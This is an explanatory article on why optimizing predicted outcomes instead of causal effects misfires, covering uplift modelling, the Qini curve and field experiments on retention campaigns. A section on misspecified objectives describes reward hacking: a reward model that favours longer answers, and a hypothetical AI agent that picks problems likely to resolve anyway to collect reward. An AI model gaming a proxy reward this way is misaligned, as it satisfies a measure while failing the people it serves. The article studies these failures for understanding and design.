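# Optimizing correlates instead of causal effects: response models, uplift models and the rewards of AI agents

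## Outcome levels, causal effects and misspecified objectives

An optimizer is a system that chooses actions to make some quantity as large as it can. Examples include a program that picks the recipients of a mailing and an AI agent trained on a reward. The people who build such systems usually care about the change that the system's actions cause, but they often have it maximize an outcome that tends to accompany that change and in many cases would have happened anyway. Marketers have made this mistake for decades and have measured its cost, and a single mailing decision can illustrate it.

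A bank can send one more letter offering a savings account, to either Anna or Ben. Anna will open the account with probability 60% if she gets the letter and 58% if she does not. For Ben, the probabilities are 12% and 2%. A bank that writes to the customers most likely to open an account will choose Anna and gain 0.02 accounts on average, whereas writing to Ben would gain 0.10.

*Generating Incremental Sales*, a 2007 white paper from the British consultancy Stochastic Solutions, distinguishes people who are likely to buy if a campaign includes them from people who are likely to buy *only* if it does. The paper describes a North American bank that first mailed about a tenth of its customers without targeting. About 1.1% of them bought, against 0.9% of a control group that got no letter. At 50 cents a letter and over $1,000 a sale, the extra sales brought in about four times the cost of the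 mailing. The bank then fitted a model of who buys after a mailing and wrote to the top-scoring 30%. These letters produced no extra sales, because the model had picked out people who would have bought anyway. The consultancy sells a remedy for this problem and says it altered some numbers slightly for confidentiality, but the result is no more surprising than the example of Anna and Ben.

### Potential outcomes

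Statisticians have a notation for the pairs of figures attached to Anna and Ben. Write Y(1) for what a person will do if treated (here, mailed) and Y(0) for what the same person will do if untreated. The causal effect on that person, which marketers call uplift, is Y(1) − Y(0). Let x stand for everything the bank knows about a customer: age, balance, past purchases. Künzel, Sekhon and colleagues (2017), in *Meta-learners for Estimating Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Machine Learning*, define two averages over people with the same x, and their difference:

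- μ0(x) = E[Y(0) | X = x], the baseline outcome, or what happens without the action
- μ1(x) = E[Y(1) | X = x], the outcome under the action
- τ(x) = μ1(x) − μ0(x), the conditional average treatment effect

For customers like Anna, μ0 is 0.58, μ1 is 0.60 and τ is 0.02. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, stresses that an effect in this sense is always relative to an alternative. A letter may have a large effect compared with sending nothing but almost none compared with sending an email.

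When the outcome is yes or no, only four pairs of potential outcomes are possible, and Stochastic Solutions has a name for each. Persuadables buy only if mailed, sure things buy either way, lost causes buy in neither case, and sleeping dogs buy only if not mailed.

Nobody can check which of the four a given customer is. If the bank writes to Anna and she opens an account, nobody can observe what she would have done without the letter. Holland calls the impossibility of observing both Y(1) and Y(0) on the same unit the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. He allows that it hardly troubles us with a light switch, which we can flick on and off repeatedly, but this assumes that the room is the same each time. We can't make a similar assumption about a customer, because once she has read a letter she can't go back to not having read it.

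More data of the same sort does not reveal individual effects. Suppose that in a very large experiment half the mailed customers buy and half the unmailed customers buy. The letter may have had no effect on anyone, or it may have persuaded half of all customers to buy and put the other half off buying. The records fit both possibilities equally well, so the practical target is τ(x), not the individual effect. Künzel and colleagues show that little is lost by this, because the estimate of τ(x) with the lowest mean squared error is also, by that measure, the best available estimate of the effect on any one person with characteristics x.

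Randomization makes τ(x) measurable. The average effect over a population is the average of Y(1) minus the average of Y(0), and the two averages can be estimated from different people. If a coin toss decides who gets the letter, the mailed and unmailed groups differ only by chance, so each group's average outcome estimates the corresponding average for the whole population. The same holds within each group of similar customers, provided that every kind of customer has some chance of being mailed and some chance of not being mailed. Marketers call the randomly chosen untreated group a holdout.

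Without the coin toss, a simple comparison goes wrong in a way that Holland writes out exactly. Where the treatment has the same effect on everyone,

observed difference = causal effect + (baseline of the treated − baseline of the untreated).

Suppose bank staff choose loyal customers for a mailing. Without the letter, 10% of loyal customers and 2% of the others would buy, and the letter raises either rate by one percentage point. Recorded purchase rates will then be 11% among customers who got the letter and 2% among those who didn't. Of this nine-point gap, one point is the effect of the letter and eight are the difference that would exist without it. (If effects vary between people, the first part becomes the average effect among those treated, and the second stays the same.) The eight-point difference is due to confounding, because loyalty is a common cause of getting the letter and of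 buying, and so makes the two go together beyond any effect of one on the other.

### Observing an action and setting it

Judea Pearl's notation separates the two quantities confused in the example of the loyal customers. P(Y | a) is the probability of outcome Y among cases where someone took action a. P(Y | do(a)) is the probability of Y if we intervene to make a happen, regardless of what would otherwise have determined it.

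People who carry umbrellas get home with wet shoes more often than people who do not. P(wet shoes | umbrella) is therefore higher than P(wet shoes | no umbrella), and carrying an umbrella is a useful predictor of wet shoes. But handing out umbrellas at random would not make anyone's shoes wet. Rain causes people both to carry umbrellas and to get wet shoes, and under random assignment, who gets an umbrella no longer depends on rain.

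A more accurate prediction of an outcome is still not an estimate of an action's causal effect on it. *Everything Is Prediction* champions prediction as the basis of machine learning, but it concedes that getting from predictions to causal effects requires assumptions that are not themselves predictive, such as a randomized design. It also points out that a variable can predict an outcome very well because it is a *consequence* of that outcome. For example, a call to the bank's account-activation line strongly predicts that the caller has opened an account, but persuading more people to call would not lead to any new accounts.

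Confounding and choosing the wrong objective are separate mistakes that are easily confused. A bank can avoid confounding completely and still write to Anna. If it mails a random sample and fits a model to the results, the model correctly estimates μ1(x), which is a do-quantity. But the bank's goal is the difference between two do-quantities, so ranking customers by μ1(x) alone is still a mistake. The usual remedy requires randomized data, but randomization does not prevent this mistake if the objective leaves out the outcomes of customers who were not mailed.

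### Response, risk and uplift models

Marketing firms have used three kinds of model to decide whom to contact.

| Model | What it estimates | Whose records it uses |
|---|---|---|
| Response model | μ1(x) | Treated people only |
| Risk model | μ0(x) for a bad outcome, such as leaving | Ideally, people left alone |
| Uplift model | τ(x) | Treated and untreated people, usually from a randomized experiment |

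*Real-World Uplift Modelling with Significance-Based Uplift Trees* (Radcliffe and Surry, 2011) describes a response model as fitting P(O = 1 | x; T), the probability of a purchase O for a customer in the treated group T. An uplift model fits P(O = 1 | x; T) − P(O = 1 | x; C), where C is the control group. The response model does not use the control group, and according to Stochastic Solutions, even firms that had kept one almost always removed its members from the data before fitting their response model.

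A risk model predicts which customers are most likely to cancel, but not whether a phone call would keep them. In a paper on customer retention, Stochastic Solutions warns that the customers at greatest risk are not necessarily the most cost-effective to save, and that retention programmes can raise the cancellation rate as well as lower it.

Radcliffe and Surry begin their history with statistical credit scoring in the early 1950s. Firms later applied the same methods to their customer lists. Penetration models identified people who resembled existing owners of a product, and purchase models narrowed the comparison to recent buyers. Response models came next and were an advance, because firms now tried to link the purchase to the mailing, either by a coupon code or by counting whatever a customer bought in the weeks after the letter went out. Neither method establishes that the letter caused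 the sale. Radcliffe and Surry suspect that people took the models to be causal partly because the word "response" sounds causal.

The two of them began work on the problem around 1996, while building commercial marketing software, and in 1999 they published an outline of what they called differential response modelling. They used decision trees, which repeatedly split customers into smaller groups, but chose splits that separate people whom the treatment affects a lot from people whom it affects little, rather than buyers from non-buyers as in an ordinary tree. Victor Lo, who worked in direct marketing at Fidelity Investments, introduced a different method in 2002, which he called "true lift". He ran an ordinary regression on treated and untreated customers together, with extra terms that let the effect of the mailing vary with each customer characteristic. To score a customer, he subtracted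 the predicted response without the mailing from the predicted response with it.

Other groups worked on the problem independently, and nearly all coined their own terms for it. Many firms fitted one model to the treated and another to the untreated, then subtracted the second model's predictions from the first's. Radcliffe and Surry, who were selling a competing product, report that this approach tends to fail badly in all but the simplest cases. Künzel and colleagues, who had no such stake, found in simulations that no method was uniformly best.

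By 2011, firms accepted control groups as the way to measure what a campaign had achieved. Yet Radcliffe and Surry complained that most campaigns still chose their targets with models that had nothing to do with that measurement. These firms optimized the outcome level even though they judged their campaigns by causal effect, so ignorance of the goal does not explain the mismatch.

### Misspecified objectives and Goodhart's law

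AI researchers call this objective misspecification, a gap between the quantity a system optimizes and its designers' goal. A proxy is the measurable quantity that stands in for the goal. Reward hacking occurs when a system does well on the proxy but badly on the goal.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) formalize the idea in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. A proxy reward is hackable if there are two policies (rules for choosing actions) that it ranks in the opposite order to the true reward. Their example is a robot that should clean three equally important rooms, and either cleans a whole room or leaves it. A reward for cleaning only the attic and the bedroom is not hackable, because it never ranks two choices of rooms in the opposite order to the true reward. A reward for cleaning only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both of the other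 rooms. In the example of Anna and Ben, purchases among those mailed are a hackable proxy for extra purchases. Writing to Anna scores higher than writing to Ben on purchases among those mailed (0.60 against 0.12) but lower on extra purchases (0.02 against 0.10).

Skalse and colleagues prove that once a system may randomize freely among its actions, every proxy is hackable unless it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or one of the two rewards is constant. Hackability therefore means that a proxy can mislead, but is little guide to how often it will. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues investigated this in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) by generating many small artificial environments with pairs of true and proxy rewards, and optimizing the proxy harder and harder. In 19.3% of their experiments, the true reward ended below a level it had reached earlier. The environments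 were very simple and the proxies were random mixtures, so the figure does not carry over to real systems, but it is evidence against assuming that every imperfect proxy leads to disaster.

The gap can also arise without training. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (Belenky, Itria and Johns, 2026) describes the same defect in deployed agents. It occurs when a user's instructions leave something out and the easiest plan that satisfies them literally is one the user would have refused.

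Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, says that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes it as amplifying misspecification, since a small gap between proxy and goal grows under strong optimization. Garrabrant distinguished four ways this can happen, which *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) develops further. In *regressional* Goodhart, the proxy is the goal plus noise, so selecting the highest scores also selects for noise, as when a basketball team drafts on height alone. In *extremal* Goodhart, optimization moves the proxy into a range where its old relationship to the goal no longer holds. In *adversarial* Goodhart, other agents exploit the proxy for their own aims, like the people in the colonial Indian story who bred cobras to collect the bounty on dead ones.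 In *causal* Goodhart, the most relevant kind here, the proxy and the goal are correlated, but raising the proxy does not raise the goal.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a hypothetical example from AI. A reward model is a network that scores a language model's answers during training, as a stand-in for human judgement. If informative answers are better and also tend to be longer, the reward model may learn to give longer answers higher scores. Training against it will then produce longer answers that are no better. The paper adds that in its own experiments this failure would look much like the regressional kind.

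Causal Goodhart requires the optimizer to intervene on the proxy, not just use it to select among existing options. An editor who picks the longest of ten answers already written will probably get a more informative one, because length still correlates with information among those answers. A writer paid by the word will pad, which makes an answer longer without making it more informative.

Manheim and Garrabrant define the causal kind more narrowly, as cases where the regulator's own action breaks the relationship between metric and goal. The regulator may act on a cause that the two share, as when a teacher drills general test-taking skills and two tests no longer predict each other as well. It may act on a link between goal and metric, or it may set the metric directly, as a teacher does by changing grades. This can happen even when the regulator understood the original relationship correctly.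 For example, a developer with a perfect map of wind speeds can make it inaccurate by building too many windmills. The wider sense, in which changing the proxy never affected the goal, fits most of the marketing cases.

Taking the campaign as a whole, the bank's mistake is better classified as causal than as regressional. A campaign's response rate depends on what the letters do and who receives them, and a targeting system can raise the rate just by changing who receives them. At the level of individual customers, the mistake resembles the regressional kind, since μ1(x) = τ(x) + μ0(x), the goal plus a nuisance term. But the baseline μ0(x) differs systematically between customers, so it is not noise, and better data will not shrink it. It can also be higher where the effect is smaller, as with Anna and Ben.

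### Where the substitution enters

A system can end up with outcome level in place of causal effect through four different parts of its design.

The most familiar case is the choice of whom to act on, which the bank got wrong. An AI agent has the same flaw if it can choose which problems to work on and is rewarded whenever a user's problem ends up solved, because training will favour choosing problems that would soon have been resolved without its help.

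A firm can also credit a campaign with sales it didn't cause. Suppose a customer has already decided to buy when a discount coupon arrives. She will probably use it, and the sale will carry the campaign's code. The firm will count the letter as a success, even though it paid for postage and gave up part of the price.

Logged data (records of past actions that nobody randomized) introduce the error through confounding. A system that learns from the bank's old mailings to loyal customers will estimate the effect of a letter at nine points when the true effect is one, even if its designers asked for causal effects.

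The last problem is the metric itself. A firm may notice that customers who open its newsletter spend more, and set a system to increase opens. Even if the system chooses its recipients well, is credited only for the opens it causes and learns from a flawless experiment, it may still produce no extra sales.

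## How ranking by predicted outcome selects the wrong targets

Outcome level can replace causal effect in several places. The choice of whom to act on is the easiest to analyse, because the whole error is one term missing from a firm's accounts.

### The missing term

Let π(x) be a firm's mailing rule, which equals 1 if the firm mails customers with characteristics x and 0 if it doesn't. We measure money in units of the profit on one sale, so Y is 1 for a customer who buys and 0 for one who doesn't. Let c be the cost of a letter. If a letter costs $1 and a sale earns $20 in profit, c is 0.05.

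Suppose the firm credits its campaign with every purchase by a customer who got a letter. The campaign's profit, averaged over all customers, is then

attributed profit = E[π(X)(Y(1) − c)].

Customers who get no letter add nothing to this sum, so the firm maximizes it by writing to everyone whose expected purchases exceed the cost of a letter (μ1(x) > c). We call this the response rule.

But customers who get no letter still buy things, and the firm earns as much from their purchases as from anyone else's. Its true profit is

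true profit = E[π(X)(Y(1) − c)] + E[(1 − π(X))Y(0)].

The extra term is not a constant that the firm can safely leave out. Each time the firm adds a customer to the mailing list, the term falls by that customer's baseline, μ0(x). Collecting everything that depends on the mailing rule gives

true profit = E[μ0(X)] + E[π(X)(τ(X) − c)].

The first part is what the firm would earn if it mailed nobody, and no mailing rule can change it. The second part is largest when the firm mails everyone with τ(x) > c, which is the uplift rule. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) gives the same rule for public services such as housing and job training. If the budget covers only some people, the best policy according to the paper is to treat those with the largest effects until the money runs out.

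Baselines cannot be negative, so μ1(x) is never smaller than τ(x). A firm that follows the response rule will write to everyone the uplift rule would select, and also to customers whose purchases exceed the cost of the letter but whose *extra* purchases do not. If the number of letters is fixed, these customers can displace people whom a letter would have persuaded.

Take four segments of 10,000 customers each, with the same $1 letter and $20 profit per sale. The names are only for convenience.

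| Segment | Buy without a letter | Buy with a letter | Uplift (points) | Attributed profit if mailed | True profit from mailing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Regulars | 20% | 20.5% | +0.5 | $31,000 | −$9,000 |
| 2. Waverers | 4% | 10% | +6 | $10,000 | $2,000 |
| 3. Strangers | 0.5% | 0.6% | +0.1 | −$8,800 | −$9,800 |
| 4. Grumblers | 12% | 9% | −3 | $8,000 | −$16,000 |

Under the response rule, the firm mails the regulars, the waverers and the grumblers, since all three groups buy at rates above 5% when they get a letter. Its accounts show a profit of $49,000, but it has lost $23,000 compared with sending nothing. The $72,000 gap is the profit on 3,600 purchases that these customers would have made without a letter.

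Under the uplift rule, the firm mails only the waverers and earns $2,000, but its accounts attribute a profit of $10,000 to the campaign. A manager who compared the two campaigns by attributed profit would therefore choose the one that loses money and would have no reason to suspect a mistake.

### Persuadables, sure things, lost causes and sleeping dogs

The four customer types describe individuals, whereas a segment is a mixture of them. Persuadables and sure things buy if they get a letter, and sure things and sleeping dogs buy if they don't. For any segment, therefore:

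- μ1 = share of persuadables + share of sure things
- μ0 = share of sure things + share of sleeping dogs
- τ = share of persuadables − share of sleeping dogs

In a response model, a sure thing raises a segment's score as much as a persuadable does. If the letter puts none of the regulars off, 20% of them are sure things and only 0.5% are persuadables, but their score is twice that of the waverers. Lost causes distort the ranking less, because they don't buy and so lower a segment's score.

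It is easy to see how a firm could create sleeping dogs. *Better Retention with Uplift Modelling* (2019), a sales leaflet from Stochastic Solutions, gives the hypothetical example of a phone company that rings a valued customer to offer a free handset if she extends her contract. She had not realized that the contract was over, and asks to cancel. In its earlier paper on sales campaigns, Stochastic Solutions suggests that a bank that advertises "one of the highest interest rates available" may prompt a contented customer to check a comparison site. The grumblers' purchase rate falls from 12% to 9%, so at least 3% of them must be sleeping dogs.

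The same paper plots the types on a chart, with the chance of buying without a letter on the horizontal axis and the chance of buying with one on the vertical axis. Persuadables sit at the top left, sure things at the top right, lost causes at the bottom left and sleeping dogs at the bottom right. Uplift is the height above the diagonal. A response model in effect mails everyone above a horizontal line, including the sure things. A penetration model, which looks for people who resemble existing owners, in effect mails everyone to the right of a vertical line. This is worse because it favours sure things and sleeping dogs and misses many persuadables.

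The boundary for the uplift rule is a sloping line, parallel to the diagonal and c above it. The waverers and the grumblers show why a horizontal line doesn't work. They lie at almost the same height, 10% and 9%, so a response model barely distinguishes them, even though the waverers are the only segment worth mailing and the grumblers are the most expensive to mail.

### A score can correlate with uplift and still fail

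A response score is not unrelated to uplift, because uplift is one of its ingredients. Since μ1 = μ0 + τ, the covariance across customers, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise together, splits into two parts:

Cov(μ1, τ) = Cov(μ0, τ) + Var(τ).

The covariance between the response score and uplift is Cov(μ0, τ) + Var(τ). Since Var(τ) is never negative, this sum is positive unless high baselines go with low effects strongly enough to cancel the variance. In the four segments, Cov(μ0, τ) is −8.7 and Var(τ) is 10.5 (in squared percentage points), so the covariance between score and uplift is 1.8 and their correlation is about 0.08.

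Although the correlation of 0.08 is positive, it is weak, and whether the score beats random selection depends on how many letters the firm sends. With 10,000 letters, the firm would mail the regulars, who have the highest score, and lose $9,000. Mailing 10,000 random names would lose only $8,200 on average. With 20,000 letters, the firm would also mail the waverers, who rank second, and lose $7,000, compared with an average of $16,400 for random selection. The grumblers, the worst group to mail, rank third. The score can do worse than chance despite the positive correlation because a covariance describes the whole list, while a firm with a small budget mails only the top of it.

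The covariance can also be negative. Suppose baselines in three segments are 2%, 4% and 6%, and the uplifts are 3, 2 and 1 percentage points. Purchase rates with a letter are then 5%, 6% and 7%, so the response model ranks the segments in reverse order of uplift. Radcliffe and Surry describe such a case, in which an offer works best on customers who normally buy little and who still buy relatively little after receiving it. They report the opposite pattern in retail, where mailings often seem to have the most effect on high spenders. In that case, a response model and an uplift model are likely to produce similar lists.

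### Why a more accurate response model does not help

The purchase rates in the table are the true ones, so the firm that lost $23,000 was in effect using a perfect response model fitted to unlimited data. More data of the same kind would bring an imperfect model closer to μ1(x), and the firm's decisions closer to the ones that lost $23,000.

Greater accuracy can even be harmful. Suppose the firm's model at first cannot distinguish the regulars from the waverers and scores both groups at 15.25%. The firm has 10,000 letters to send, so it picks names at random from the two groups and loses $3,500 on average. It then buys data on past purchases, and the improved model correctly scores the regulars at 20.5% and the waverers at 10%. The firm now sends all the letters to the regulars, and its loss rises to $9,000.

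Much of the predictable difference between customers comes from their baselines. If baseline and uplift are uncorrelated, the correlation between a perfect response score, μ1, and uplift, τ, equals the standard deviation of τ divided by that of μ1. If the standard deviation is 5 points for baselines and half a point for uplift, the correlation is only 0.10. Adding a variable that predicts the baseline but not the uplift makes the response model more accurate but lowers this correlation further.

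Ranking people by predicted risk can also select the wrong targets. Liu and colleagues cite an American programme that assigned unemployed people to job-search services according to how long a model expected them to claim benefits. The model predicted better than those of other states, but expected time on benefits was generally unrelated to how much the services helped, so a more accurate forecast would not have solved the problem.

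### Response and risk rules err in opposite directions

Uplift is μ1 − μ0. A response rule ranks people by μ1 alone, which would be correct if everyone had the same μ0, because differences in μ1 would then be differences in uplift. A risk rule puts people with the lowest μ0 first, which would be correct if treatment brought everyone to the same final outcome, because the people who would do worst without treatment would then gain the most from it. Liu and colleagues give an example that may come close to this. If a cash grant is extremely effective at preventing homelessness, it may be enough to predict who would otherwise become homeless.

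Mailings rarely work like that. If the firm in the example wrote first to the customers least likely to buy, it would start with the strangers and lose $9,800. The response rule starts with the regulars, and neither rule selects the waverers.

*Causal Scoring* (Fernández-Loría and Loría, 2022) uses a simple model to explain why the best targets often lie between the two extremes. Each person has an inclination U to do what the firm wants and does it if U is above zero. A nudge adds the same amount δ to everyone's U. This changes the behaviour only of people who were just below zero, since those far below still don't act and those already above would have acted anyway. In the paper's plotted example, with δ = 0.5 and a logistic spread of inclinations, the nudge raises a 5% chance of acting to 8%, a 44% chance to 56% and a 95% chance to 97%. The effect forms a bell-shaped curve when plotted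 against people's average inclination, with lost causes at the low end and sure things at the high end.

In this model, people with higher baselines also have higher outcomes after the nudge, so a response rule and a risk rule rank people in opposite orders. The response rule starts with the sure things and the risk rule with the lost causes, and the most persuadable people are in the middle of both rankings. *Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (2023) found this pattern in a field experiment on student aid, where reminders helped students with intermediate baselines most.

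Some populations cover only part of the curve. Fernández-Loría and Loría point out that even the most likely buyers in an advertising campaign often have less than a 10% chance of buying. Everyone is then on the rising side of the bell, so the people with the highest baselines are the most persuadable, and a risk rule puts the entire list in the wrong order. The model also assumes that the nudge pushes everyone equally hard in the right direction, which rules out sleeping dogs. If the nudge persuades some people more than others, baseline becomes a less accurate guide to persuadability, and if it repels some of them, the best targets can have any baseline.

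There may still be good reasons to help those at greatest risk, even when others would benefit more. Liu and colleagues accept that a housing agency may want to put the most vulnerable first. They ask the agency to defend this as a moral choice and not assume that it is also the efficient one.

### Measuring a ranking with the Qini curve

A firm that ranks customers by uplift can't observe any individual's uplift, so it has to check the ranking by comparing groups. The usual tool is the Qini curve, which Radcliffe named by analogy with the Gini coefficient of income inequality.

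The firm takes data from a randomized experiment and sorts the customers by score, highest first. At each depth k in the list, it estimates how many extra sales the letters produced among the top k customers:

extra sales = sales to treated customers − sales to control customers × (number treated / number of controls).

The final ratio scales the control group up or down to the size of the treated group. Plotting the estimate against depth gives the curve, and a random ordering gives, on average, a straight line to the same end point. The Qini coefficient is the area between the two, which different authors scale in different ways. For the four segments, mailing progressively more of the list would produce these extra sales:

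| Letters sent | Ranked by uplift | Ranked by response score | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 600 | 50 | 90 |
| 20,000 | 650 | 650 | 180 |
| 30,000 | 660 | 350 | 270 |
| 40,000 | 360 | 360 | 360 |

Averaged over all depths, the uplift ranking is about 343 sales above the random line and the response ranking about 128. The response ranking's figure is positive for the same reason that the correlation was. Surry and Radcliffe prove in *Quality measures for uplift models* that the area under the curve minus the area under the random line equals the negative of the covariance between uplift and position in the list.

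A positive Qini doesn't guarantee a profit, since the Qini curve leaves out the cost of the letters. Mailing the four segments in order of response score loses money at every cut-off.

The Qini coefficient is also a proxy, and it can favor the wrong model. *UpliftBench* (Li, 2026) tested it on 100 simulated versions of an infant-health dataset with known true effects and a continuous outcome. Given two models, the Qini coefficient picked the one with the more accurate effect estimates 52% of the time, barely better than chance. A related measure based on differences in average outcomes did so 73% of the time. Li could not explain the failure and did not detect it in two other families of continuous data, so the result is a reason to check other measures alongside the Qini coefficient rather than abandon it.

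Li also identifies a limitation of the Qini coefficient, which by definition depends only on the order of the scores. Adding ten points to every prediction leaves it unchanged. This doesn't matter if the firm has a fixed number of letters to send. But the uplift rule compares τ(x) with c, so a model that orders customers perfectly can still put the cut-off in the wrong place.

### Estimating uplift

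With enough data and sufficiently flexible models, the two-model method (a model of treated customers minus a model of controls) gives the right answer, an advantage over any response model. With less data it is weaker, because each model is fitted to predict purchases rather than the difference the letter makes. If 1.0% of controls and 1.1% of treated customers buy, both models will mostly learn who buys, and may discard the variables that determine whom the letter affects. The two models' errors also accumulate when the firm subtracts one prediction from the other.

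To show this, Radcliffe and Surry generated 64,000 artificial customers, each with two characteristics, x and y, drawn at random from 0 to 99. They assigned about half to treatment. A control customer's outcome was a random number between 0 and x. Treatment added 3 plus a tenth of a random number between 0 and y. The average outcome without treatment therefore ranges from 0 to about 50, depending only on x, and the average effect of treatment ranges from 3 to about 8, depending only on y.

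They then fitted an ordinary decision tree to each group. Both trees split customers by x alone. Subtracting one tree's predictions from the other's gave predicted effects between 4.6 and 6.5 that varied with x. The true effect does not depend on x, so all of that variation was noise. They also built a tree to find differences in uplift. It split mainly on y and predicted effects from about 3 to 8. On a version of the Qini coefficient scaled so that 100% is an ideal ranking, the subtracted trees scored 8.44% and the uplift tree 25.72%.

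Radcliffe and Surry designed the example to make the two-model method fail, and they scored the trees on the same data they used to fit them. They also report that two simple linear regressions that kept both characteristics scored 19.45%, because the x terms largely cancel in the subtraction. The example therefore shows how the method can fail but doesn't establish how often it will.

Victor Lo's single regression relies on interaction terms, which are products of the treatment indicator T (1 if treated, 0 if not) and each characteristic. With a single characteristic x, the model is

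predicted outcome = a + b·x + g·T + h·T·x.

The predicted uplift is the part that treatment adds, g + h·x. An ordinary linear regression with every interaction included is algebraically identical to two separate regressions, but it gives the uplift its own coefficients, so an analyst can test h directly or shrink it towards zero when the evidence for it is weak.

Uplift trees go further by searching for differences in effect during fitting. Among treated customers, waverers buy at 10% and grumblers at 9%, so an ordinary tree would probably not separate them. An uplift tree compares their uplifts, +6 and −3 points, which differ by nine points. Choosing the split with the widest gap is risky, though, because very small groups produce extreme results by chance. Radcliffe and Surry tried various penalties for small groups and found none that worked well in general. They settled on a test of statistical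 significance, in which a split's score rises with the square of the gap in uplift and falls when any of the four groups (treated and control, on each side of the split) is small. They then remove splits whose uplift changes too much when they resample the data, and average the predictions of ten or twenty models.

A causal forest also averages many trees that split on differences in effect. Wager and Athey (2015) proved in *Estimation and Inference of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Random Forests* that such a forest's estimates approach the true effects as data accumulates, and showed how to attach confidence intervals to them. Current versions use honest splitting, in which one part of the data determines the groups and another part estimates the effect in each. Without this separation, a tree would pick groups where the treatment looked effective by chance, then estimate the effect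 from the same chance results. A forest still needs data in which treatment is random, or as good as random once the analyst has accounted for the recorded characteristics. *United in Currency, Divided in Growth* (2026), which uses causal forests to study the effects of the euro, notes that the method cannot create random variation where there is none.

Methods designed around uplift do not always perform best. Singh (2026), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Comparison of Meta-Learners and Causal Forests*, compared four methods on nearly 14 million records from the advertising company Criteo, which had assigned treatment almost at random. A single model that took treatment as one more input did best, with a Qini coefficient of 0.376. Subtracting one model's predictions from another's came close, at 0.350, so that approach does not always fail as it did in Radcliffe and Surry's example. A causal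 forest scored 0.252, though Singh could run it on only a tenth of the data. The forest's 95% confidence interval for the effect included zero for 98% of customers. Noisy estimates of a causal effect can lead to worse decisions than steadier estimates of the wrong quantity, according to *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same* (2021).

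## Experiments that compared targeting by outcome with targeting by effect

A firm that knew τ(x) exactly would do best to rank its customers by it. Real firms have only noisy estimates, so they need experiments to find out whether targeting by effect or by outcome works better in practice. Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2024), in *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, note that there was little evidence on this until recently. They cite a 2018 paper on customer retention as an early comparison.

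### Risk of leaving and response to an offer

To reduce churn, the loss of customers, subscription businesses usually predict who is about to leave and offer those customers an incentive to stay. In *Retention Futility*, Ascarza (2018) observed that researchers had written a great deal about how to make these predictions, but nothing about whether the customers most likely to leave were the right ones to target.

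Ascarza tested this with two field experiments. A membership organization in North America added a gift to the renewal message for a random group of members. A mobile phone company in the Middle East texted a random group of customers an offer of extra credit when they topped up. For each experiment, she used random forests to estimate how much the offer changed the chance of leaving for customers with different histories. She then compared the results of targeting customers by their risk of leaving with those of targeting them by their estimated response to the offer.

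According to the American Marketing Association's *Eva Ascarza Receives 2023 Weitz-Winer-O’Dell Award for Retention Futility*, targeting by response reduced churn by 4.1 to 8.7 percentage points compared with targeting by risk, and in some cases targeting the riskiest customers increased churn. The offer was the same under both rules, so Ascarza concludes that some retention programmes fail because they target the wrong people, even when the incentive is good.

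The two rules must have picked substantially different customers. A customer on both lists gets the offer whichever rule the firm follows, and a customer on neither list never gets it, so the comparison depends only on customers who are on one list and not the other. Let π_e(x) equal 1 for customers whom the effect rule selects, let π_r(x) equal 1 for those whom the risk rule selects, and let τ(x) be the reduction in churn that the offer causes. Then

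advantage of the effect rule = E[(π_e(X) − π_r(X)) τ(X)].

The difference in brackets is zero wherever the rules agree, so the advantage is large only if the rules disagree about many customers, or about customers who respond very differently.

Ascarza, Neslin and colleagues (2018), in *In Pursuit of Enhanced Customer Retention Management*, suggest that the customers closest to leaving may be so unhappy with the company that nothing would keep them. Many of them would then be lost causes in the terms of the earlier sections.

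Most customers on a high-risk list, however, would stay without an offer. In a prediction contest that Ascarza, Neslin and colleagues cite, about 2% of all customers left. Customers in the riskiest tenth were about twice as likely to leave as average, so about 96% of them would have stayed anyway. If an offer kept half of the 4% who would have left but drove away one in fifty of the others, the firm would gain almost nothing.

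### When a retention call makes customers leave

Ascarza, Iyengar and Schleicher (2016), in *The Perils of Proactive Churn Prevention Using Plan Recommendations*, reported on a retention campaign that drove away many more customers than that. They worked with a South American mobile operator whose customers bought a fixed amount of credit each month and received a bonus with it. Customers who ran out could buy more credit, but without a bonus. Many would have saved money on a larger plan, and the operator's managers hoped that customers on a suitable plan would be less likely to leave.

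The experiment covered 64,147 customers, all of whom had spent more than $47 a month and had received no targeted promotions for three months. The researchers randomly assigned 10,058 of them to a control group. The operator phoned the other 54,089 and recommended its two largest plans, at least one of which would have been cheaper for the customer in each of the previous three months. Anyone who accepted within a month also got $15 of extra credit in each of the next three months.

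Over those three months, 6.4% of the control group left the company, compared with 10.0% of the customers the operator called. The difference of 3.6 points has a standard error of 0.3, so chance can't explain it. The calls also had no measurable effect on how much the remaining customers spent.

| Customers | Churn without a call | Churn with a call | Effect of the call (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
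| All | 6.4% | 10.0% | +3.6 |
| Steady monthly spending | 6.1% | 8.8% | +2.7 |
| Variable monthly spending | 6.7% | 11.5% | +4.8 |
| Rising spending | 6.6% | 9.0% | +2.4 |
| Falling spending | 6.3% | 10.9% | +4.6 |

An analyst who looked only at customers who accepted the offer would have concluded that it slightly reduced departures. Only 828 customers accepted, and 5.9% of them left, compared with 6.4% of the control group. But customers chose whether to accept, and those already thinking of leaving probably had less reason to accept. The harm occurred among the 53,261 who turned the offer down, 10.1% of whom left.

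Ascarza and her co-authors propose two explanations. One is that the call disrupted customers' inertia. People often stay with a phone company because they never consider leaving, and a call about switching plans may prompt them to look at competitors too. If so, the call should also have led customers to change plans on their own, without the bonus. Among customers who rejected the offer, 8.18% changed plans, compared with 6.54% of the control group.

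Self-selection among the people who rejected the offer can't account for this difference, because almost everyone the operator called rejected it. Even if none of the 828 customers who accepted would have changed plans without the bonus, the rate among all called customers is still about 8.1%. The experiment supports the idea that calls reduced inertia, although the researchers couldn't see whether the customers who left had joined a competitor.

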